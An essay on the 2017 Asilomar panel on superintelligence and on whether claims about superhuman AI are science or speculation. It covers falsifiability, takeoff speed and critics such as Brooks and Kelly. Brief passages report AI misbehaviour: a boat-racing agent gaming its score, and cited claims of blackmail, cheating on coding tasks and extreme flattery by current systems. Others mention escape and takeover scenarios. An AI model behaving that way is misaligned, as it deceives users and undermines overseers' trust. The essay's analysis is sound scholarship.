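# Superintelligence as science or speculation: the 2017 debate over what would follow human-level AI

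## The question put to nine panellists at Asilomar in 2017

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best human minds in practically every field. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term with his 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. His definition covers general wisdom and social skills as well as science. For some years afterwards, AI researchers, philosophers and a few very rich businessmen argued over whether anyone could say something serious about such a machine before it existed. In January 2017, many of them met for a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, where nine panellists gave short answers to big questions in a session titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Much of the debate from roughly 2014 to 2019 concerns the assumptions behind those answers.

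### The terms

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a machine that can do about the full range of intellectual work a person can. Narrow AI does one kind of task, sometimes better than any person, but cannot apply that skill to anything else.

Designing AI is intellectual work, so a human-level machine could do AI research and help build a somewhat better machine, which would in turn be a better researcher. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and a rapid rise in ability resulting from it is called an intelligence explosion. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because each round might bring a smaller gain than the last or take longer.

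Takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, by whatever route. People call it fast or "hard" if it would take something like days, and slow or "soft" if it would take years or more.

### What AI could do in January 2017

Every AI system of the time was narrow. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist on the panel, told Conn (2017) a month later, in *Bart Selman Interview*, that a self-driving car doesn't know that it is driving you anywhere or what driving is. In slides for an earlier talk, which the Future of Life Institute put online, he borrowed an example from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When told that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", people see at once that "it" means the table. Selman listed this sort of common sense among the important unknowns for AI.

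DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google owns, built AlphaGo to play Go, a board game with more possible positions than there are atoms in the universe. No program can search through them all, and strong human players rely on a feel for the position that they find hard to put into words. AlphaGo used neural networks (software that adjusts itself in response to examples), which first learned to predict the moves of good human players and then improved as the program played against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program could look ahead along only a few sensible lines of play. In January 2016 DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. That March it beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, by four games to one.

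AlphaGo unsettled people because it came so early. In the *New York Times* article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Metz (2018) recalls that even leading researchers had assumed such a program was another ten years off. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had called its existence unlikely two weeks before the announcement. If leading researchers could be wrong by a decade about one well-defined task, their estimates of when human-level AI would arrive were less reliable than they had seemed. But progress can also stall. Selman pointed out in the same interview that the field had seen very exciting progress several times before, and that it had then stopped. AlphaGo therefore gave people much more reason to doubt long forecasts than to believe any particular short one.

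AlphaGo's style of play was also a reason to take superintelligence seriously, because it showed that gifted people can compete at something for centuries and still fall well short of what is attainable. Scott Alexander, a blogger who attended the conference, reported in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* that the improved program was winning with styles that human masters had dismissed as stupid centuries ago. One master said he would have "slapped" a student for playing one of its strategies. The champion Ke Jie concluded that not a single human "has touched the edge of the truth of Go". This evidence may not extend to general wisdom, which nobody can practise the way a program practises Go. Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can play itself as many times as its owners will fund.

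Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive and another of the nine, has continued to compare other AI advances to AlphaGo. In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), he guessed that AGI needed one or two more breakthroughs as large as AlphaGo or the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models.

### The conference and the session

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, hosted the conference. Its founders, including the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, set it up in 2014. The institute held its first AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. The follow-up at Asilomar began with a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the institute, then opened to a wider group for two and a half days of talks and panels.

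In 1975 about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on safety rules for splicing DNA, and people have cited the meeting ever since as a model of scientists regulating themselves. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, think it is a bad model because it lets the people who build a technology decide which questions about it the public will hear. They make the same criticism of the invitation-only meeting of 2017 and the 23 principles for AI that came out of it. They also say that more than 1000 people attended in 2017, which cannot be right, because the institute names only a little over 150 people in its group photograph and its list of those missing from the picture.

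Superintelligence took up one afternoon. The rest of the programme dealt with automation and jobs, law, weapons and ethics. Alexander thought this arrangement was deliberate, or at least useful, because the subject carried a stigma. A researcher could tell colleagues that he was going to hear about unemployment, and also hear Elon Musk speak about superintelligence while he was there. One speaker described a postdoc who had studied AI safety in secret because he was afraid of his professor, and who later learned that the professor was doing the same.

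The session ran from three to six on Saturday 7 January. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the two questions that the organisers printed under the session's title: "If human level general AI is developed, then what are likely outcomes?" and "What can we do now to maximize the probability of a positive outcome?" Before the panel, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks, in that order. Bostrom spoke about how the problem of controlling a superintelligence bears on the problem of governing its makers. After the panel of nine, a second panel of six discussed technical research on safety.

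Both printed questions assume that somebody has built human-level AI, and neither is the question in the title. A person can have a view on what would happen then while thinking that human-level AI is unlikely. The organisers had held a separate session that morning on whether human-level AI would come at all and what stood in the way.

### Who sat on the stage

Tegmark moderated. Several of the nine had a stake in the event, and most had a public position on its subject.

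| Panellist | In 2017 | Connection with the conference or the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Philosopher, Oxford | Author of *Superintelligence*; gave a talk in the session |
| David Chalmers | Philosopher, New York University | No part in organising or paying for the conference |
| Sam Harris | Writer and podcaster with a training in neuroscience | Prominent public voice for caution about AI |
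| Demis Hassabis | Head of DeepMind | Also spoke in the morning session |
| Ray Kurzweil | A director of engineering at Google | Author of *The Singularity Is Near*; also spoke in the morning |
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX | Sponsor; gave the institute $10 million in 2015; co-founder of OpenAI |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, Berkeley | Member of the organising committee |
| Bart Selman | Computer scientist, Cornell | Member of the organising committee |
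| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Sponsor; co-founder of the institute; gave a talk in the session |

LeCun and Etzioni were both at Asilomar, on the morning panel about creating human-level AI. LeCun was still in the room in the afternoon, since the *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to make advanced AI safe, mentions a back-and-forth between him and the second, technical panel. The organisers therefore included the best-known doubters, but on a panel that was asked a different question.

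How much this matters depends on what the doubters doubted. Metz reports that at a dinner in 2014, LeCun and his Facebook colleagues tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong to think AI dangerous. In March 2018 Etzioni said that AI systems were so limited that it made no sense to spend much time worrying about superintelligence, and that among AI scientists the case for starting to worry was "very much a fringe argument". On those occasions both men were objecting to present concern, not claiming that superintelligence is impossible. If Etzioni had been on the panel, it might well have stayed unanimous that superintelligence is possible, but the matter would have seemed less pressing.

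Etzioni added that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers, not AI researchers. The panel is fair evidence against that, since Russell, Selman and Hassabis were all AI researchers of standing. But it isn't evidence of how many of their colleagues agreed with them, because two of the three had helped to organise the conference and the third ran a company whose leaders believed they had found a path to superintelligence. Measuring how common the view is would require a survey of people who did not volunteer to discuss the subject.

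Alexander, who was in the audience, wrote that the conference did a fine job of making everyone aware that everyone agreed on the value of safety research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

### What the panel answered

Tegmark began with a quick round in which each panellist could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". The round took about three minutes (Pepping, 2017, *AI Superintelligence*), and most of what people later repeated about the panel comes from it.

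**Is superintelligence possible?** All nine thought so. According to Metz, each panellist said "Yes" until the microphone reached Musk, who said "No", and the audience laughed because everyone knew he thought superintelligence was possible and very dangerous. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* seems to place the joke one question later. Musk told the same audience that "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending".

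The question was roughly whether the laws of physics allow superintelligence. Marketing AI Institute's account gives three assumptions behind the yes, namely that intelligence is an engineering problem, that processing power has no physical limit, and that a machine past some threshold could quickly improve itself. Weaker assumptions are enough. Something better than a brain is possible if the brain thinks by physical means and evolution did not happen to hit on the best thinking device that physics permits. Processing power may well have a limit, so long as it is far enough above the brain's. The third assumption concerns speed, so a person can reject it and still say yes. Unanimity on a claim this weak is not very surprising, though some philosophers would still dispute it. Two years later Chalmers debated Daniel Dennett in Brooklyn before more than 1200 people, under the title *Is Superintelligence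 Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019).

Asked whether superintelligence would actually happen, the panellists again said yes, with small reservations that deserve more attention than they got. Bostrom, whose book had done more than any other to make people worry, said only "probably". Harris said yes, unless some catastrophe or other world-changing event prevented it. His answer assumes that the technology will keep improving until it gets there unless something drastic stops it. Selman noted that earlier bursts of progress had fizzled out, which suggests that research could also stall for a very long time on problems nobody knows how to solve, without any catastrophe. He concluded that people should assume neither that recent progress would continue nor that it wouldn't.

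The panellists disagreed about how long superintelligence would take to follow human-level AI. Musk thought that a machine which matched the most inventive human might overtake all of humanity combined within "a matter of days". 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017) describes the others as agreeing on a span of years and Musk as playing to the crowd. Marketing AI Institute's account reports that more than one panellist expected it to take days, but quotes only Musk. Tegmark remarked that the timescale makes a huge difference. If the transition took years, people could notice a mistake and correct it.

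Selman did not quite accept the question. He expected machines to pass human ability in a number of areas "but not in all at the same time", and called it "an uneven process". Kurzweil made a similar point, which Big Think transcribed from the video. He said people dismiss each advance as not really AI once a machine has made it, so they will argue over AGI when it comes and realise only later that it has been around for a few years. If either of them is right, there is no clear moment from which to start counting the days or years. A system could be far better than people at some kinds of research while still failing at things a child can do, and whether to call it "human-level" would be partly a matter of choice. Later experience supports Selman's view. In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis calls current systems "jagged intelligences",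 amazing at some questions but still capable of failing at elementary ones when the wording changes a little.

The organisers had allowed for a third answer earlier in the week. On the Wednesday, a workshop panel that included Selman discussed recursive self-improvement under the heading "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?" Saturday's question did not include "no takeoff".

Later accounts left out the qualifications in the panellists' answers. In April 2017 the writer Kevin Kelly, who was attacking the idea of superhuman AI, wrote in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that nine gurus had all agreed superhuman intelligence was "inevitable and not far away". Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*, which favours regulation, makes the same mistake when it says they all agreed that superintelligence might be just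 years or a decade off. But "years" was the answer to how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, not when human-level AI would arrive. Some panellists had dates in mind (Kurzweil's was 2029), but the panel did not agree on one. A few weeks later, Selman told Conn that opinion on when superhuman AI would emerge, and how broad it would be, covered "quite a spectrum", with no consensus.

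### What the panel left open

None of the panellists had to say whether the subject was science. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged Harris on this point in person at a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him, and Metz took him to mean that no one could prove Harris's argument right or wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025) make a related charge more calmly in *Making AI Inevitable*. They argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society look like disagreements about the machines but are really philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history. That seems right about much of the debate, but not all of it. Whether AI systems can speed up AI research can be measured, and by May 2026 Hassabis was saying, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on it. Axios added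 that systems were not yet improving on their own.

The panel also disagreed about what would follow, including how fast it would happen. Bostrom thought a slow transition would be desirable but found it hard to see how one would come about, because the first developer stood to gain so much. Hassabis hoped that the leading developers might agree to stop and check their systems, for years if necessary. Patrick Lin, an ethicist in the audience, told the Future of Life Institute that he was struck by Kurzweil's point that even a perfect AI would leave people with the political problem of guarding against those who abused its power.

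The panellists also disagreed about what to do in 2017. Harris said that a distance of fifty or a hundred years is comforting only to someone who knows how long it takes to build superintelligence safely. Etzioni replied, in effect, that current systems were too limited to give anyone much to work on. Selman took a middle position. He was certain that the risk was not zero and that the harm could be very great, and he thought this justified serious work by part of the research community. He did not think that everyone on Earth needed to worry about it.

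## What makes a claim about superintelligence scientific or speculative

The title of the Asilomar session asked whether superintelligence was science or fiction. Somebody who answers "fiction" could mean any of four things:

- Superintelligence is impossible in principle, whatever its makers know and however much they spend.
- It is possible in principle, but nobody will ever manage to build it.
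- Somebody may build it, but not soon.
- It is not worth studying now.

People who hold one of these views often hold others, so the views are easy to confuse. If superintelligence is impossible in principle, nobody will ever build it, and there is little reason to study it except as philosophy. But it may be possible even if nobody can build it this century, and anyone who thinks it is fifty years away already accepts that it is possible. Concluding that it is not worth studying now because it is not coming soon also requires some idea of how long preparation would take.

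### What people said between 2016 and 2018

Braga and Logan (2017), in *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, said that superintelligence is impossible in principle. They called the singularity, which they took to mean that computers will become more intelligent than people, "basically science fiction". In their view, human intelligence includes imagination, humour, purpose and much else that a computer cannot have because it has no sense of self. They admitted that this list was subjective. They wanted to stop enthusiasts from lowering the standard for human intelligence until machines could meet it.

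The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the definition. Braga and Logan would not call a machine intelligent if it did better science than any person but took no joy in it, yet such a machine would have most of the powers that worried Bostrom. David Chalmers made this point in his 2019 debate with Daniel Dennett, saying that what matters for human survival "is what those systems can do". Of the items on the list, only goals bear directly on danger, since a machine that aimed at nothing would be much less worrying. But Chalmers meant "goal" in a thin sense, in which a program trained to win at Go already has one.

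In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi divided the debate into two churches, the Singularitarians, who believe in true AI, and the "AItheists", who don't. He thought both were mistaken. He wrote that true AI "is not logically impossible, but it is utterly implausible", a passage that the blog New Savanna (2017) quotes and disputes. His reason was that nobody knew how to begin engineering it, partly because people understand so little about their own brains. This is a reason to think that true AI was not close in 2016, but a weaker reason to think that nobody will ever build it, because people may learn how, and because engineers sometimes succeed without the understanding that seemed necessary. For example, DeepMind built AlphaGo although strong players could not explain their own feel for the game.

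Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith later argued in a book that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that they had shown only that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques.

Some documents made claims about both timing and possibility. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) reported the findings of a Stanford study panel whose members included Rodney Brooks and Oren Etzioni. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind" and added that machines with long-term goals and intent of their own were unlikely in the near future. In a news article reposted by the site gotcha!, Stuart Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat. Max Tegmark objected to the report's separate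 claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible. Russell, a leading advocate of safety research, therefore agreed on timing with Brooks and Etzioni, two of its best-known critics.

In 2016 Etzioni asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "in more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never", according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. He took this to show that experts did not see a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell answered in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he could as easily have written the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". "Inevitable" overstates the result, but they were right that researchers can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still think it dangerous.

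In July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's warnings "pretty irresponsible". According to Metz, he reasoned that panic at such an early stage could deprive people of the benefits of self-driving cars and AI in health care. Demis Hassabis told Metz he found both men's views extreme. He said the threat was not there yet, so people should "use the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare.

Two advocates of safety research went further than Hassabis in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected superintelligence later than most experts did, but still wanted research to start at once because they thought making such machines safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination, much as dealing with climate change does.

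In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage (2015) thought that many critics had missed the book's point. They wrote opinion pieces that treated the limits of current AI as a refutation, though Bostrom had allowed that highly intelligent machines might be decades off and had argued that the safety problem was hard enough to start on anyway. Brundage judged that the book demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", the view that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously today. That judgment is a little generous, because the book shows that the distance of superintelligence is not enough to justify ignoring it, but not how much work the risk deserves. That depends on how long safety research takes and what else the researchers could be doing.

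### Brooks and the problem of magic

Rodney Brooks had a different complaint, about how people argued over AGI. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017), he wrote that he would like AGI to exist and that this had always been his motive for working in robotics and AI, but that nobody had any idea whether it could exist.

Rodney Brooks started from Arthur C. Clarke's remark that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. He imagined someone bringing Isaac Newton to the present and handing him an iPhone. Newton would see it play a film, give light and do sums at enormous speed, but he would not know how it worked, so he would not know what it could not do. He might expect it to run forever, as a prism does, because he would not know that it needed charging. He might also wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thought that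 people talking about AGI in 2017 were in Newton's position. They did not know how to build it, so they did not know its limits, and they soon argued as if it were "powerful without limit". Nobody can refute an argument of that kind, and Brooks called it faith-based and unscientific.

This is close to a test that the philosopher Karl Popper proposed for scientific theories. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false.

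Brooks's version applies to a kind of argument that people really make. Suppose one person proposes to keep a superintelligence on a computer with no network connection, and another replies that it would get out because it is so intelligent. The reply works equally well against every other precaution, so it gives no information about this one. But an argument can pass the test by naming a mechanism. Brundage lists some of the advantages that Bostrom thought AI would have over brains: people can copy it, edit it, and give it more memory and processing power. These are definite properties, and an engineer can ask about their limits. Brooks's test can therefore rule out particular arguments, but not the whole subject.

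Rodney Brooks did not always meet his own standard. In a section called "Hollywood scenarios", he complained that pessimists imagine today's world with one new machine in it. He predicted that merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then more belligerent ones, all long before any evil superintelligence. People would adapt along the way, so the challenges would not be "sudden and unexpected". He may be right, but this is a confident forecast about how AGI will arrive, and he had just said that its properties were "completely unknown".

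Most of the other errors in his list concern timing, and for these he gave evidence that anyone could check. One is assuming that rapid growth will continue. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007, and at that pace it would have held 160,000 by 2017. The best iPhone of 2017 held 256, because nobody needed to carry more music than that. Another is assuming that a machine that does one thing well has the abilities of a person who does it well. A program of the time could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", but it could not answer questions such as what shape a Frisbee is or whether a person can eat one. This was a good reason in 2017 to think that human-level AI was not near, but it no longer is, because ordinary chatbots now answer such questions.

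### The exchange in Palm Springs

In March 2018, Sam Harris warned that the world was in an arms race towards AI, which might leave researchers too little time to build superintelligence safely. Brooks responded that Harris had made his argument up. Harris replied, "I would take this personally, if it actually made sense." Metz, whose newspaper obtained a recording, writes that a moderator stopped the two men and asked for questions. Etzioni took the microphone, promised not to grandstand, then went on stage at Brooks's urging and criticised Harris for three minutes.

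Nobody seems to have examined the premises of Harris's argument separately, though some were easy to check. Whether countries and companies were racing was a factual question, and Metz's article mentions that the Chinese government had said it would spend billions to lead the world in AI and that the Pentagon was courting the industry. Whether competition makes developers careless is harder to establish, but the history of other industries offers some evidence. But Brooks's charge fits the premise that superintelligence might take longer to make safe than to build, because in 2018 nobody could measure either length of time.

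*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) renewed the charge of speculation against a narrower target. It replied to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence trained by current methods would have alien aims and kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu work at Mechanize, and they write that critics tell them the company will destroy the world. They do not dispute that superintelligence is possible, and they grant that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from one that does not exist yet. But they argue that a theory about how training shapes a machine's aims should predict something about machines already trained by current methods. They call a theory that predicts nothing until superintelligence arrives "functionally unfalsifiable".

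This is a better test than Brooks's, because the other side can see what it would have to supply to pass. It is less clear that Yudkowsky and Soares fail it. They list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing AI systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery of users, and say that their theory predicts such things. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and so fits a theory of human-like drives better. That may be a good answer, but it compares how well two theories fit the evidence, which would be impossible if evidence had no bearing on Yudkowsky and Soares's theory.

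### What the human brain proves

The usual reply to the claim of impossibility in principle is that general intelligence already exists. Dennett, who was no enthusiast for superintelligence, made this point about conscious AI in Brooklyn in 2019, saying, "We're robots made of robots made of robots." He meant that people consist of cells and smaller parts that work mechanically, with no secret ingredient, so one could in principle make a conscious AI out of other materials.

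Dennett said of intelligent, conscious AI that "we're not going to see it". He said that a bridge across the Atlantic is also possible, but nobody will build one in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought that people should want intelligent tools instead of artificial colleagues, because there were already plenty of conscious agents. He also thought that building such an AI would be far harder than people imagined. IBM's Watson had taken many lifetimes of brilliant work, and he put it at "a fraction of one percent" of an intelligent, conscious AI.

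Dennett's bridge analogy distinguishes what is possible from what will happen, but it suits AI badly. Chalmers answered that people would have strong reasons to let machines act for themselves, as Tesla had done when it added a button that let the car follow its own directions on the motorway. Finance and the military would have stronger reasons. Nobody was trying to build the bridge, whereas Metz reports that by 2018 OpenAI had the explicit goal of creating superintelligence with safeguards. That doesn't prove that anyone would succeed, but it removes one of Dennett's reasons for expecting that nobody would seriously try.

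The brain is also evidence only for intelligence at the human level. Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, suggested in a remark quoted by Brundage that AI might one day hit "a kind of wall" because the problems grow exponentially more complex, and that human intelligence may face the same wall. This might explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than people, are not superintelligent. Computers would then end up about as smart as people but with quick access to much more knowledge. Bengio offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody could do better than informed guesses. Brundage thought that settling the question would require a rigorous account of what intelligence is and how far it can be improved, which the field lacked.

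Popper held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable. Strictly, the claim that superintelligence is possible fails this test because no number of failed attempts would refute it, whereas one working superintelligence would refute the claim that it is impossible. The claim that there is life on some other planet fails for the same reason, but astronomers' search for it is generally accepted as science. Believers in superintelligence can also make their claim falsifiable by attaching a date to it, as Kurzweil did when he forecast human-level AI by 2029.

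### Claims that begin with "if"

Engineers can work out which villages would flood if a dam burst, whether or not they think it is likely to. Both questions printed in the Asilomar programme had the same conditional form. The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn also take this approach in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), where they call superintelligence a "speculative prospect". They say they will not argue that it is plausible or probable, and that they want to analyse "what would follow" if it were coming this century. A reader who is sure it isn't coming can treat the paper as an intellectual exercise.

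Bostrom and colleagues still derive policy advice from it. Their method is meant to work for people with very different politics. For an aim such as economic equality, let X be the weight that a given person thinks governments should put on it today, and let Y be the special circumstances of a transition to superintelligence. They look for a function f that turns X into the weight the same person ought to put on that aim in circumstances Y. In the simplest case, f(X) = X + c, so everyone should change their weight by the same amount, wherever they began. They compare this to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. They acknowledge that the method would be useless if f had no pattern and each ideology needed its own answer.

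Some participants in the debate think there are patterns in what would follow human-level AI. In the scenario they describe, the risk that AI destroys humanity is not very small, so almost everyone has reason to want more effort on safety than they would for an ordinary technology. Almost everyone also has more reason than usual to want agreements between developers, because those racing to be first may skimp on safety research or refuse to wait for tests.

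How much anyone should act on this now depends on how likely the scenario is, which the paper sets aside. The scenario also differs from the dam example, where engineers' knowledge of how water behaves connects the "if" to the "then". Some of the paper's links are nearly as well supported, such as the one from competition to carelessness, because they concern people and companies. Others concern what the machine itself could do, such as the claim that it might discover a doomsday device that is cheap and easy to build. Brooks's worry about magic applies to those as much as ever, because making a claim conditional doesn't limit the powers it gives the machine.

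In a 2015 interview quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), the computer scientist Michael Littman drew a similar line. He said it was fine to raise awareness and scope out possibilities, but that proposing specific safety mechanisms was like trying to engineer airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He called the context "still absurdly speculative". Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who classify sceptics by their supposed mistakes, reply that researchers have published a great deal of safety work. This shows that people can do such work before superintelligence exists, but not that the work would apply to superintelligence.

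Some conditional claims can eventually be tested directly. Musk, for example, forecast that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within days. If anyone builds a machine that has clearly reached the human level, the following weeks will show whether he was right. But if he was, the answer will come too late for anyone to use. Until then, people have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much AI already speeds up AI research.

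### What would have counted as evidence in 2017

Each of the four claims had its own evidence for and against it, including some that people could have looked for at the time.

| Claim | An observation in its favour | An observation against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | A discovery that human thought depends on something no machine can reproduce | A physical system that thinks, such as the human brain, with no sign that it needs a special ingredient |
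| Nobody will ever build it | Each further gain in ability costing vastly more than the one before, as Bengio's wall would imply | One learning method that masters many unrelated tasks without redesign |
| Not soon | Programs that still lack common sense after large increases in data and computing power | A program that can answer Brooks's questions about the Frisbee photograph |
| Not worth studying now | Safety researchers who can find nothing to test on existing machines | An existing program that pursues its assigned goal in a way its makers did not intend |

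The evidence was strongest for the claim that AGI would not arrive soon. Brooks could fairly say that AGI research was stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that had troubled the field for at least fifty years.

There was little evidence on whether anyone would ever build superintelligence. Brooks wrote in October 2017 that machine learning needed special-purpose code and a custom design for each new kind of problem. That December, DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi using a single method. AlphaZero was only weak evidence against his claim, because all three are board games with fixed rules.

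Researchers could already study a program that had pursued its goal in a way its makers did not intend. OpenAI trained a system to collect as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game, and according to Metz, it did so by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Whether lessons from the game would carry over to a superintelligence was a separate question. Observation alone could not settle whether such research was worth doing, because that also depends on how much a person minds a small chance of a very great harm, and on which other problems would lose attention.

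### Who decides whether a prediction came true

Observations can test a claim about superintelligence only if people agree on what they have observed. Kurzweil complained to the panel that people dismiss each advance as not really AI, which suggests that they may not agree. In remarks transcribed by Big Think, he described AI as "the field of things we haven't done yet". Under that definition, no machine could ever prove a sceptic wrong, so the sceptic's view would be unfalsifiable.

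Brooks had wanted his opponents to state limits, and on 1 January 2018 he stated his own in a long list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. He predicted that no AI system would have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. For a robot that understands people the way a six-year-old does, he wrote "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

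In the summer of 2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, described a scoring category he had added, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to arrive earlier than he predicted but are not what people had promised. Waymo's taxis, for example, carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but when a car can't handle a situation, remote staff can tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right. Brooks had meant cars that drove themselves without such help. Kurzweil could call this the habit he complained of. But Brooks then agreed to count taxis like Waymo's towards his prediction that fifty big American cities would not have driverless services before 2028, which made that prediction more likely to fail.

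Brooks's prediction about the six-year-old has a date, but it is harder to settle than a count of cities with taxis. It requires a robot to have "any real idea" about its own existence or that of humans, and two people could watch the same robot for a week and disagree about whether it did. They might also disagree about whether a machine and a child belong on one scale of understanding. Kevin Kelly's claim that superhuman AI is a myth rests largely on the view that no such scale exists.

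## Whether "smarter than humans" is a meaningful comparison

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* ranks minds on a single scale, from less intelligent to more. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), an AI system starts far below the human level "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". It later matches an individual person, then all of humanity combined, and finally reaches what Bostrom calls strong superintelligence, vastly beyond humanity's combined level.

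Kevin Kelly published his attack on this picture in April 2017, three months after the Asilomar panel. The essay, which is on his site The Technium, makes five counter-claims, and four of them are about intelligence itself. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Human minds are not general-purpose, and machine minds won't be either. Cost will limit how well anyone can reproduce human thought in other materials. And no dimension of intelligence is infinite. (His fifth, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, is about what a very intelligent machine could get done.)

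### One dimension or many

Kelly thought that people like Bostrom treat intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, that increases from small animals to geniuses to superintelligence. He compared this to the old ladder of evolution, with fish below reptiles and people at the top. Biologists have given up the ladder because the ancestors of a cockroach have been surviving for as long as the ancestors of a person. Kelly asked how anyone would rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other ways.

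He was right that any single number would be arbitrary. To produce one, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, somebody would have to divide thinking into kinds of task, decide how much each kind counts, and combine the scores. A system might score 3.56 on one such model and something very different on another that is just as sensible. IQ tests don't solve the problem. In people, skill at the puzzles may go together with wider abilities, but it need not in a machine. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, noted that an algorithm could already beat most people at IQ tests, though it plainly could not do most people's jobs.

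The comparison can still be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, answered Kelly with a baseball example in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit both accurately and hard. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, and is therefore a better centre fielder than he is.

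If A scores higher than B on every dimension, A comes out ahead however anyone weights them. The weights matter only when each is ahead on some dimension, and in those cases Kelly's complaint is fair. Suppose a machine scores 9 for mathematics and 3 for tact, and a person scores 5 and 6. The machine is ahead overall if mathematics counts for more than three-sevenths of the total weight, and behind if it counts for less.

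Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is closer to Felten's case, because it requires exceeding people "in virtually all domains of interest," which can be judged one domain at a time without an overall score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially does need an overall score to plot on its vertical axis. Kelly's objection is therefore stronger against the graphs than against the definition.

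A reader replied to Felten that people know which skills make a centre fielder and can measure them, and asked whether anyone knows this about intelligence. The analogy does have this gap. Being ahead on every dimension is also a very demanding condition, which a machine may not have to meet. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a long blog post in reply to Kelly, proposes counting only the skills that help a system predict and influence the world, whether people call them higher intelligence or just a different style of thinking. People, for example, decide whether to cut down a wood even though squirrels are better at finding acorns.

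Kelly himself came close to granting that "smarter than humans" can be a meaningful comparison. He listed about two dozen kinds of mind that might exist one day, and the first, which he thought the easiest to imagine, was "a mind like a human mind, just faster in answering". Such a mind would be faster than a person and match them on every other dimension, so it seems reasonable to call it smarter rather than merely different.

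### The cost of copying a brain

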